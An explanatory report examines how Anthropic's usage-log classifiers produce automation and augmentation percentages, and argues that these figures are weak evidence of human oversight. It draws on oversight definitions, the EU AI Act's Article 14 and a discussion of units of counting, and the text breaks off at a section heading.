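# Measuring how much human oversight occurs in real AI use

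## How usage logs become figures on human involvement

AI companies store what people and programs send to their models and what the models send back. Some now have language models read large samples of these records and count what they find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also sorts its records by how the user took part, such as by handing over a whole task or working on it with the AI. Many readers take the resulting percentages as evidence of human oversight, which means that a person can understand, judge and change what an AI system does, and uses that ability when it matters.

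AI systems already produce more than people can comfortably read, so how much oversight occurs is a practical question. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's AI agents (systems that act through software tools) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents wrote.

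Two of Anthropic's own figures for API traffic, the requests that software sends to a model without going through a chat window, show how hard such percentages are to interpret. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classed 77% of business use on the API as automation, against about 50% of use on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. Five months later, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that 73% of tool calls on the same API appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. A tool call is one action an agent takes through software, such as editing a file or sending a message. The two figures seem to conflict, because the first suggests little human involvement in about three quarters of the traffic and the second suggests some involvement in about the same share.

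Both figures can be true, because the researchers counted requests for the automation figure and agents' actions for the tool-call figure, and asked the classifier a different question each time. But a reader who wants a measure of oversight will conclude that most businesses let Claude work unsupervised if they use the automation figure, and the opposite if they use the tool-call figure.

### What the provider can see

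A usage log records what a person or program sent to an AI system and what the system returned. It is a by-product of running the service, and how much of a person's work it captures depends on the product.

A chat site's log records the conversation from the opening message to the last reply, but not what the person does with the answer. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first study in Anthropic's series, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) listed several things they could not observe, including whether users fact-checked a response against other sources, copied code into their own programs or took the text only as inspiration.

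API traffic gives a narrower view. Each API record consists of one request from a customer's program and the model's answer, with no stored link to earlier or later requests. Programs often include standing instructions and earlier messages in a request, and a classifier can read these. But Anthropic has no reliable way to group separate requests into a session, meaning all the exchanges that belong to one continuous piece of work. It also cannot see what the customer has built around the model, so the record could be identical whether a clerk approves every output before it is sent out or nobody looks at it.

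The most complete usage logs come from the coding agent Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands for the user and by default asks permission before each action. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the company can follow a session from start to finish, time how long the agent works before it stops, and count how often users interrupt it. But these logs cover a narrower range of uses than API logs, because Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering, while the API serves thousands of different customers.

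Reports on these data usually treat the API as a stand-in for businesses and the chat site as a stand-in for consumers. Anthropic describes the API as "mostly capturing uses by businesses", but both matches are rough. The chat samples behind the 2025 figures come from Free and Pro accounts and exclude companies on Team or Enterprise plans, yet many people use Free and Pro accounts for work. Anthropic (2026) classed only around 35% of weekday conversations as personal in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, which counted chat together with Cowork, its agent for general office tasks. The Decoder reported that the February 2026 data showed coding shifting to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share, so some of the traffic counted as business comes from programmers working at a keyboard.

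### From record to percentage

Anthropic's tool for this work is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented as a way to study millions of conversations without having people read them. Their motives included protecting privacy and coping with the volume of conversations. They estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

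Each run begins with a sample of usage logs. For their study of collaboration patterns, Handa and colleagues drew one million Claude.ai conversations from a single week in December 2024. Later editions also used seven-day samples until June 2026, when Anthropic began sampling traffic every day. The unit in the chat data is the conversation, so one heavy user can count many times.

A language model then reads each record and answers fixed questions about it. Tamkin and colleagues call each answer a facet. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns in a conversation, but identifying the topic or the style of collaboration requires a model. A classifier here is a language model prompted to read a record and choose one label from a list. In the first study, a small Claude model first judged whether each conversation possibly involved an occupational task. Each conversation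 that passed was then matched to one of the nearly 20,000 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The collaboration pattern was identified through a separate question.

The next step is to group the conversations, which Clio can do from the bottom up. It turns a short summary of each conversation into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. It then clusters neighbouring summaries with a standard algorithm called k-means and has a model write a title for each cluster. For their main results, Handa and colleagues instead used the O\*NET tasks as ready-made groups and crossed them with the collaboration labels. This showed them how people used Claude for a particular task as well as across the whole sample.

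Privacy filters apply throughout the process. The model is instructed to leave private details out of its summaries and cluster titles, and a further check removes any cluster whose description still contains some. Small groups are also removed. In the first study, a task had to occur in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts to be included. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues kept that minimum for countries and for combinations of country and task, but required at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts for clusters built from users' requests.

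Dropping small groups probably has little effect on a percentage calculated from a million records, but it matters more to anyone interested in unusual uses. Anthropic acknowledges in its work on agents that tasks performed by only a few customers will not appear. If three hospitals were testing an agent with access to patient records, it would be useful to know how they checked it, but the published clusters would not include them.

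### The five collaboration patterns

The labels at the centre of the business–consumer comparison are five collaboration patterns. Handa and colleagues defined them and gave an example of each.

| Pattern | What the person does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Delegates a complete task with minimal interaction | Asks for a technical document to be put into Markdown format | Automation |
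| Feedback loop | Goes back and forth, mainly reporting what happened outside the chat | Pastes in a program's error message, tries the fix, then reports the next error | Automation |
| Task iteration | Goes back and forth, refining what the AI produced | Asks for a draft marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it | Augmentation |
| Learning | Seeks an explanation rather than a finished task | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
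| Validation | Uses the AI to check the person's own work | Asks whether the logic of a database query is correct | Augmentation |

The automation share is the percentage of records labelled directive or feedback loop, and the augmentation share is the percentage labelled task iteration, learning or validation. The distinction comes from labour economics, where automation means that technology substitutes for human work and augmentation means that technology complements it. The researchers designed the categories to study how AI might affect jobs, not to measure oversight. The name "validation" can mislead anyone who uses them to measure oversight, because it covers people asking the AI to check their work, not people checking the AI's work.

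The published prompt gives the classifier the conversation and instructs it to identify the "primary collaboration pattern", with attention to how the person structures requests and engages with the AI. It then defines the five patterns. If a conversation shows several, the classifier should pick the most frequent one. If the pattern is unclear or there is too little context, it should answer "None", and it should use that option "liberally", because "for only some conversations will this task be possible". Before answering, the model writes two or three sentences of reasoning with specific examples from the conversation. The prompt does not cover whether the person read the output, tested it or could have corrected it.

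Despite the encouragement, few records seem to end up under "None". *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation, leaving about 3% for everything else. In the first study, the shares were 57% and 43%, which add up to 100%, so the researchers presumably excluded the "None" answers before calculating them. Nearly every conversation may fit one of the five patterns, or the model may tend to choose a named option when given five.

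The meaning of "feedback loop" may also have shifted. In the original example, a user passes on error messages. In June 2026, Anthropic illustrated the label with someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the original definitions, that is task iteration, because the person is refining the AI's output. This one example does not prove that the classifier's instructions changed. But feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation, so blurring the two definitions can change the reported split between automation and augmentation.

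Suppose a shop manager pastes a customer's complaint into the chat window, asks for a polite reply and copies the result. The classifier has only one request and one answer to work from, and will most likely label the conversation directive. The conversation is grouped with others about business correspondence and adds one to the automation count. That count doesn't change if the manager then rewrites half the letter and shows it to a colleague before sending it.

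### Who does the counting

Anthropic produces these figures about the use of its own model, Claude, and uses Claude as the classifier. The company releases data alongside its reports, including collaboration patterns by task. Outside researchers can recalculate the percentages from this data, but they cannot read individual records to check whether "directive" was the right label.

Access is also limited inside the company. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a small number of employees can read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the usage policy. In the study of agents, Anthropic compared the classifier's labels with internal data where possible, but its researchers could not manually inspect the API records. These restrictions are reasonable because the logs contain people's private questions and companies' confidential business. But as a result, confidence in the figures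 has to rest mostly on the published method and a limited set of checks.

Social scientists have well-developed standards for judging such methods, which come from content analysis, the practice of turning text into counts. Communication researchers built up the practice during the twentieth century by studying newspapers, propaganda and broadcasts. The researcher first decides what counts as one case, such as an article, a paragraph or a whole speech, and then writes rules that define the categories. Coders apply the rules to each case. Researchers then test the results for reliability, the degree to which independent or repeated coding gives the same labels, and validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its users take it to measure. A study can pass one test and fail the other. For example, coders could agree perfectly on the number of exclamation marks in a letter, but that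 number might still be a poor measure of the writer's anger. A language model that labels usage records is also a coder. It works faster and more cheaply than a person, but its labels need the same tests.

### The argument under test

About three quarters of business API traffic carries the automation label, against about half of consumer chat. The inference that businesses therefore oversee AI less than consumers do needs testing. Few people state it in full, but parts of it are common. Appel and colleagues introduced the 2025 rise in directive conversations by saying that users were "entrusting Claude with more autonomy". When augmentation recovered on Claude.ai, Appel and colleagues suggested in the January 2026 edition that product changes may have encouraged more "human-in-the-loop interactions". A trade-press article on that edition, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves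 Human Oversight*, makes the claim about oversight explicit in its title.

Getting from the percentages to the conclusion takes six premises.

1. The automation label stands for little oversight. This requires that people who delegate a whole task also tend not to examine the result.
2. An API record and a chat conversation are comparable cases. One is a single request and response, possibly a fragment of a much longer job, while the other may run through many exchanges in which a person has time to object or refine.
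3. The labels are repeatable. If the same record came out as directive on Monday and task iteration on Tuesday, part of any difference between two samples could be noise.
4. The labels are correct, and equally so on both kinds of traffic. A classifier that makes mistakes at the same rates everywhere will usually make a real gap look smaller. One that errs differently on API records than on chats can produce a gap where none exists.
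5. Signs of a human in the record show real checking. A follow-up message or a click on "approve" would have to mean that somebody looked at the work and judged it.
6. What the record leaves out does not matter. Reviews, tests and approvals that happen in a customer's own systems would have to be rare, or else about as common among businesses as among consumers.

Failures of these premises can bias the result in either direction. If delegating a task and overseeing it are separate things, even perfect labels will not support the conclusion. Oversight looks greater than it is when users approve every action without reading it, and smaller when reviewers work in software that Anthropic cannot see. If companies employ more of those reviewers than private users do, the true gap between the two groups could be narrower than the published one, or reversed.

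## What automation, autonomy, involvement and oversight each mean

Automation, autonomy, involvement and oversight are different things, and a piece of work can have a lot of one and very little of the others. Premise 1, that the automation label stands for little oversight, sounds plausible because people often don't distinguish these words in everyday speech, where a process that runs automatically is one that nobody watches.

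### Four definitions

In the usage reports, automation describes the form of an exchange. Handa and colleagues defined it as the AI carrying out a task directly "with minimal human involvement". In January 2026, Appel and colleagues wrote that automation covers patterns "focused on task completion", which sets no limit on how much the person takes part. In June 2026, Anthropic restored a limit, describing automated conversations as those where a person asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input.

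AI autonomy is how much of the decision-making in a task the person leaves to the AI, regardless of how many exchanges they have. Appel and colleagues added it to the Economic Index as a separate measure, and used the request "Translate this paragraph into French" to explain why. The request is high in automation because the person hands over the whole task at once, but low in autonomy because Claude has little to decide. Their classifier scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and the average on Claude.ai was 3.4. API records scored lower on average, even though far more of them were labeled automation. In the June 2026 data, calculations, translations and question-and-answer exchanges scored lowest. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored high because the AI has to choose among many possible designs.

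*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy differently, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. One of its examples of high autonomy is an agent that can only use a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised. Anthropic's classifier would probably give the same agent a low score, because doing sums involves so few decisions. Anyone who applies the paper's definition to Anthropic's scores could wrongly take a low score to mean that a person was supervising the agent.

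Human involvement is any part a person takes in the exchange with the AI, whether or not they check the AI's work. Typing a request, pasting in an error message and clicking "approve" all count. Reading the result later in another program does not count, because the exchange is over. People are not necessarily less involved when the AI does more. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn in conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations as in those matched to the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns.

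The working definition of human oversight is still a person's ability to understand, judge and change what the AI does, and the use of that ability when it matters. Definitions in the research literature differ mainly in how formal the arrangement has to be. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires only supervision by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system or its effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) more strictly defines oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing risk, and requires organisations to assign people to it and train them.

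The choice of definition affects the comparison between businesses and consumers. Under the strict definition, hardly any private chat could count as overseen, however carefully the user read the answer, because nobody assigned that user to oversee the AI. Businesses would then oversee AI more than consumers almost by definition. The looser definition is fairer because a careful private user can also meet it.

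### Six cases

The cases in this table are invented, but they are ordinary uses of AI. Each label is the one the original rules would most likely produce.

| Case | Label | AI autonomy | Involvement in the exchange | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop owner who knows no French asks for a paragraph in French and posts it online | Directive (automation) | Low | One request | None, because the owner cannot judge the result |
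| A programmer pastes error messages back for an hour without reading the code | Feedback loop (automation) | Fairly high, because the AI chooses every fix | At every step | Weak: the programmer finds out whether the code runs, but not what else it does |
| A student asks how neural networks work | Learning (augmentation) | Low | A few questions | There is no delegated work to oversee |
| A retailer's program requests 500 product descriptions overnight, and an editor reads each one before publication | Directive (automation) | Moderate | None while the job runs | Strong, if the editor knows the products and can reject the text |
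| An office worker tells an agent to reorganise the shared files and approves every action unread | Directive (automation) | High | A click at every step | None in practice |
| A parent asks for a browser game, leaves the design to the AI, plays it and asks for changes | Task iteration (augmentation) | High | Several rounds | Some, because playing the game reveals many of its faults |

The retailer and the office worker are the hardest cases for premise 1. Both would probably get the directive label. An editor judges every output the retailer uses, although nobody takes part in the exchanges that produce them. The office worker takes part in every action without judging any of them. Ranking the two by how often a person appears in the record would wrongly place the office worker above the retailer on oversight. How often real users behave like the office worker is a separate question that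 needs evidence about approvals.

The student's case shows a problem with using the augmentation share to measure oversight. The student should be wary of a wrong explanation, as with a textbook or website, but Claude has not done any work on the student's behalf that somebody ought to check. If more students asked such questions, the augmentation share would rise without any change in how people supervise the tasks they delegate. A study of oversight would need to leave these conversations out of the total. The problem also affects the business–consumer comparison, because Appel and colleagues found the learning pattern to be far more common on Claude.ai than on the API.

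The translation example shows that low autonomy is not a substitute for oversight. The AI had few decisions to make, but the shop owner could not have noticed a bad one. A bilingual colleague could have checked the paragraph in a minute, but the usage log would not show whether anyone had.

### What makes oversight effective

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions for a person to achieve this and treat all four as necessary.

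- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button may be enough for a factory robot. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking. A stop button that does not work gives the person only what the researchers call a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to act well. This includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
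- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and follow it through, which requires attention. Watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, and the oversight would then fail even with a working stop button.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees an admissions system could have power, knowledge and concentration, and use all of them to mark down applicants of colour.

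On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so the researchers summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the same amount of knowledge could be enough to check marketing copy but far too little to check a diagnosis.

The conditions help explain the oversight failures in the table. The shop owner has causal power, because they can choose not to post a translation, but lacks epistemic access. The office worker could reject any action and could probably understand most of them, but has stopped looking at them. Sterz and colleagues discuss this kind of lapse as "learned carelessness", in which a system works well for so long that the person watching it turns to other things. They suggest that it could be a failure of self-control or a sign that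 the person's intentions no longer fit the role.

Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. A reviewer could meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions on paper and still miss most errors. Researchers applying the harm test would need to know what happened after the AI's output went into use, which a usage log doesn't record.

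Gaube and colleagues also separate the people who do a task with AI from the people who oversee how it goes. In their hospital example, the radiologists who use an AI tool to read brain scans belong to the "task layer". A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance belong to the "oversight layer". The boundary is blurry, since the researchers elsewhere describe a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as an example of real-time oversight. An AI company can see little of this arrangement, because the person typing into a chat window is usually doing the task and an auditor who looks at a month of results may never send the AI a message.

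One person often has to do both jobs. Sterz and colleagues warn that this can create a conflict of roles. Their example is a manager who uses AI to pick the best candidates and must also make sure the process is fair. Most chat users are in a similar position, because they want to finish the task and are also the only people who could check it.

### Five roles for the user

Graded scales of automation long predate language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

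1. The user as operator plans the work and carries most of it out. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a document when asked.
2. The user as collaborator shares the work with the agent. Either can plan and carry out steps, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
3. The user as consultant gives advice while the agent leads. The agent asks which literature to explore further, and the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
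4. The user as approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
5. The user as observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise steer the work.

Feng and colleagues stress that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. Developers can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it consult the user before each action, and they can let a weak agent run unattended on a simple job.

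The roles mostly determine how much causal power a person has, not whether the person understands the work, pays attention or wants to find mistakes. An operator who accepts every suggestion without reading it provides less oversight than an observer who follows the log closely and stops the agent as soon as something looks wrong. Feng and colleagues ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers. They also point out that an agent that can earn money entirely on its own carries similar risks to one that needs only a simple approval to do so.

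Under their definition, a user is whoever issues the initial request, which in API traffic can be another AI. If two programs exchange drafts and corrections, the record might look like collaboration even though no person took part.

Feng and colleagues argue that researchers need to look at the interaction to find out which role a user has, because the agent's code does not reveal enough. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a standby user starts to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then in more demanding ways, until the agent reaches the threshold. This would measure the least involvement the agent needs to succeed, but not how much involvement people choose to have, which may be more or less.

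### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and education. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the list of abilities from the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

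- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 adds a duty for the organisations that use such systems. They must give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

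These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation delayed the start date for the eight categories of high-risk use in the Act's Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the oversight duties unchanged. Other high-risk systems, chiefly those built into products already covered by EU safety rules, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, last updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

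Article 14 requires that effective oversight be possible. A provider could meet that requirement with a good interface and a working stop button, and the customer's staff could still ignore both. Inspectors would therefore look first at the system's design and at how the customer organises the work. Transcripts could help them, but only for some of the abilities Article 14 lists. Most tasks in a usage log, such as translating a paragraph or fixing a spreadsheet formula, are not high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to them.

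### What a transcript could show

The next table lists Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, the parts of Article 14 closest to each condition, and the evidence of each condition that might appear in a transcript.

| Condition | Nearest part of Article 14 | Possible trace in a transcript | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | (d) and (e) | The user rejects an answer or interrupts an agent | Whether anyone can stop or reverse output that a program passes on automatically |
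| Epistemic access | (a) and (c) | The user points out a specific mistake | Whether a silent user understood the answer or never read it |
| Self-control | (b), in part | Almost none | Whether the user was attentive, tired or short of time |
| Fitting intentions | No close equivalent | The user states an aim, such as finding the weak points in a draft | Whether the user acts on the answer |

The traces are more useful for confirming oversight than for ruling it out. If a user writes that the third figure in a table is wrong because it includes tax, somebody has clearly read the table and understood at least part of it. If the user writes nothing, the table may have been correct, the user may have fixed it elsewhere, or the user may not have looked at it.

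The number of corrections a person makes depends on the quality of the AI's work as well as on the person's care, so it doesn't reliably measure oversight. Suppose an editor reads 100 product descriptions and sends back every one that contains an error. The editor will send back 20 if the model makes errors in 20 of them, but only two if a better model makes errors in two, despite reading just as carefully.

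A reader of an agent's complete session transcript could learn a good deal about the user's role in Feng and colleagues' sense, such as whether the agent presented a plan for the user to edit, asked about preferences or only requested permission. The reader could seldom learn as much from a single API record.

### The trouble with "feedback loop"

The feedback loop pattern fits its group least well of the five collaboration patterns. It counts as automation, which Handa and colleagues defined by minimal human involvement, but a person in a feedback loop may send dozens of messages.

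Their 2025 prompt describes both feedback loop and task iteration as an "iterative dialogue". The person is "mainly providing feedback from the environment" in a feedback loop and refining the AI's output in task iteration. By January 2026, the published description of feedback loops no longer mentioned the environment. Appel and colleagues wrote that "users automate tasks and provide feedback to Claude as needed". That wording would cover Anthropic's June 2026 example of making an email more casual, which the 2025 rules would count as task iteration.

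If the classifier's instructions changed in the same way, comparisons between early and late editions are less reliable, because some conversations will have moved from augmentation to automation with no change in user behavior.

Either grouping is defensible. An economist could well call this automation, because the AI does the diagnosis and repair while the programmer mainly copies messages between two windows. But the programmer also runs the code every time and decides whether the result is good enough to stop. This is a real but narrow test of the AI's work, since a program can run without errors and still delete the wrong files.

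Coding agents can run code and read the error messages themselves. A job that once took a programmer an hour of pasting in errors may now need only one request, which would change its label from feedback loop to directive. Both patterns count as automation, so the automation share would stay the same even though the programmer's involvement had almost disappeared.

The grouping can also reverse a study's headline result. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) analysed Anthropic's published data on 3,364 tasks and reported that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation and 21.3% automation. They counted only the directive pattern as automation. Feedback loops, at 32.5%, made up the largest part of their augmentation share. They described these as interactions "where humans iteratively refine AI outputs", which is close to the original definition of task iteration. Anthropic's grouping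 counts feedback loops as automation, which would raise the automation share to 53.8%. Jadhav and Danve present their result as consistent with Anthropic's original analysis and say the Economic Index found a ratio of about four to one in favour of augmentation, but Handa and colleagues' figures of 57% augmentation and 43% automation give a ratio of about 1.3 to one.

Regrouping does not explain the whole difference. Appel and colleagues' figures for January 2025 imply that feedback loops made up about 14% of Claude.ai conversations, less than half the share Jadhav and Danve report. This may be because Jadhav and Danve averaged over tasks, which would give a rare task as much weight as a common one.

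Moving feedback loops out of the automation group lowers the automation share for both businesses and consumers, but hardly changes the gap between them. In November 2025, the automation share was 45% on Claude.ai and about 75% on the API, a gap of around 30 percentage points. The shares for directive records alone were 32% and 64%, a gap of 32 points.

### A scheme for studying labour

Handa and colleagues designed the five patterns to study jobs, so it would be unfair to judge them as a measure of supervision. They took the distinction between automation and augmentation from the economist David Autor, and it makes sense for their purpose to separate people who have AI do a translation from people who use it to improve their own. Appel and colleagues note that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have since used the distinction to study changes in the labour market.

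Even as a measure of labour, the scheme misses some human work. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that users might edit Claude's answers outside the chat window, so the true share of augmentation could be higher than 57%. They added that automating a simple task can enhance a person's abilities when the task is part of a larger job the person directs. Proofreading a translation is both human work and a check on the AI, and it does not appear in the record.

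Anthropic's wording has sometimes added to the confusion. Appel and colleagues used a translation example to separate autonomy from automation, but then described the autonomy scale as running "from active collaboration to full delegation", which is nearly the same distinction as the one between augmentation and automation. Their remark about "human-in-the-loop interactions" also made it easy to mistake augmentation for a sign of supervision.

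A weaker form of Premise 1 could still be true. Handing over a whole task is different from not checking the result, but the people who do one may usually do the other. The task iteration pattern gives this idea some support, because a user who asks for concrete metrics in a marketing plan must have read and judged enough of it to notice that there were none. The directive label doesn't provide comparable evidence that a user failed to read the AI's work. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to follow a sample of directive tasks beyond the log and see what people did with the results.

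## What is counted as one case of AI use

The automation share is a percentage of conversations for chat but a percentage of single requests for the API. Under Premise 2, a request and a conversation count as comparable cases. If they are not comparable, part of the difference between businesses and consumers could come from how Anthropic divides its records.

Content analysts call choosing what to count as one case "unitizing", and the choice can greatly change a result. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles about a government, each 40 sentences long with one critical sentence. Criticism then appears in 100% of the articles but only 2.5% of the sentences. Both figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to compare the figure for articles with another newspaper's figure for sentences.

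Klaus Krippendorff, whose textbook *Content Analysis* is a standard work in the field, distinguishes three units that researchers need to define:

- The sampling unit is what they draw from the whole body of material, such as one issue of a newspaper.
- The recording unit is what receives a label, such as one article in that issue.
- The context unit is the most text a coder may consult when choosing the label, such as the article and the page around it.

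For chat, the sampling unit, recording unit and context unit are all the whole conversation. In its study of agents, Anthropic sampled and labelled single tool calls, but the context unit was larger because the classifier also received the conversation up to that point and the system prompt, which contains the customer's standing instructions to the model. For the API automation share, the sampling and recording units are both the API record. The context unit is less clear, and it could greatly affect the result.

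### Six ways to count

Anthropic's reports use six different units between them.

| Unit | What it contains | Human behaviour it can show | What it over-represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A chat from the opening message to the last reply | Requests, corrections and follow-up questions | People who open many chats |
| API record | One request and the model's response | Instructions, plus any earlier messages the program sent along | High-volume customers and jobs that take many requests |
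| Tool call | One action by an agent | Instructions and replies that came before the action | Agents that take many steps |
| Turn | An agent's work from when it starts until it stops | The prompt that started the work and any interruption | Sessions with a lot of back-and-forth |
| Session | All the exchanges in one piece of work | The full sequence of prompts, approvals and interruptions | People who start many sessions |
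| Account | Everything one user or customer does | Habits over time | Occasional users, relative to how much they use the AI |

None of these is the right unit for every purpose. Tool calls are useful for studying what agents do, but Anthropic acknowledges that its sample of 998,481 calls over-represents work with many steps, such as software projects with repeated file edits. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but its share of the agents in use could be much smaller, because an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single meeting reminder.

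The choice also affects how risky agents appear. Only 0.8% of the tool calls seemed to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a person who oversees an agent is usually responsible for a whole job. If each job took 50 calls and the irreversible ones were spread at random, about a third of jobs would include at least one irreversible call.

Anthropic can count turns and sessions in Claude Code but not on the API. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes when that figure was at its peak. A short turn and a long turn each count as one, although the person has far more to check after the long one. Anthropic also reported interruptions as a percentage of turns and automatic approval as a percentage of sessions, so readers cannot add or subtract the two rates.

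A session is closer to what most people would call a piece of work, so it is fairer to compare with a conversation. In June 2026, Anthropic compared chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post or article with Claude Code sessions that produced the same thing. The median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. This difference in involvement cannot be explained by comparing a whole job with part of one, though the people who write blog posts with a coding agent may be unusual.

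### Counting people instead of conversations

Even when each conversation counts as one case, a few heavy users can greatly affect a percentage. Handa and colleagues worried that some occupations might generate many short conversations, for example because programmers open a new chat for each bug. They recounted their data by account instead of by conversation and found little difference in the mix of occupations. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues cited earlier work showing that a sample balanced by user gives substantially the same results as a random sample of conversations.

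The published recount covers occupations but not collaboration patterns, where there is some reason to expect a bigger difference. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March 2026 Economic Index that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate with Claude and much less likely to give it directive tasks. If experienced users also have more conversations each, counting by account would give them less weight and raise the directive share.

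Utah is a more extreme example. Its Claude use per person was nearly the highest of any US state in August 2025, but Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of this activity was possibly coordinated abuse. Utah's directive share was also much higher than average. After further checks, the researchers believe this activity did not drive their overall results. Still, a small group running scripts can apparently make a whole state's users look more inclined to delegate.

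Some newer studies report both the number of sessions and the number of users or organisations. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, or about 1.7 sessions each. The Decoder reported on an analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from more than 600,000 organisations, or about two each. Both averages are low, but a few organisations could still have thousands of sessions each.

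Weighting is probably a bigger problem on the API, where a program can send more requests in an hour than a person types in a year. For the 77% figure, Appel and colleagues drew a million records from customers who made up roughly half of API usage. The figure describes requests, so a company that sends a million of them has a million times the weight of a company that sends one. The percentage of businesses that mostly automate could be higher or lower than 77%, and outsiders cannot calculate it because the published data contain counts of records but not of customers.

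### One hundred pieces of work

The choice of unit can greatly change the result. Suppose people use an AI for 100 pieces of work. Fifty are single requests, such as "translate this letter". The other 50 are refinements, each with ten exchanges: a request for a draft, then nine rounds of changes. Refinements make up half of the pieces of work but 500 of the 550 exchanges, or about 91%.

If each piece of work is stored as one conversation, the classifier labels 50 conversations directive and 50 task iteration, so the directive share is 50%.

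If the same people do the same work through software that uses the API, the single requests produce 50 records and the refinements produce 500, for a total of 550. The directive share then depends on how much information the classifier has.

| How the work is counted | Cases | Labelled directive | Directive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| API records, no earlier messages visible | 550 | Up to 550 | Up to 100% |
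| API records, earlier messages visible | 550 | 100 | 18% |

If the classifier is given only the latest message and the response, all 550 records could look directive, because a message like "Make the second paragraph shorter" is a complete instruction on its own. If it is also given the earlier messages, it can recognise the 450 later exchanges as refinements. Then only 100 records look directive, made up of the 50 single requests and the 50 exchanges that open each refinement.

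The people behaved the same way in every row, reading and correcting half of their drafts, yet a study could report a directive share anywhere from 18% to 100%.

An agent typically sends the model a new request after each step, with the results of the previous step attached, and no person needs to type anything in between. Suppose ten of the 50 single requests in the example go to an agent that makes 30 requests for each job. Even with earlier messages visible, the classifier would now label 390 of the 840 records directive, because each of the agent's 300 records follows from one human instruction. The directive share rises from 18% to 46%, although people gave the same instructions as before.

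Anthropic noted in March 2026 that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. Claude Code was by then a large share of the sampled API traffic.

The unit of counting can therefore bias the API figure in either direction. When the conversation history is hidden, collaborative work looks directive. When it is visible, a long refinement is counted many times as not directive, while a long agent job is counted many times as directive. Premise 2 is false as stated, but we can't infer from that alone whether the real gap between businesses and consumers is smaller or larger than the published one.

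### How much history the classifier saw

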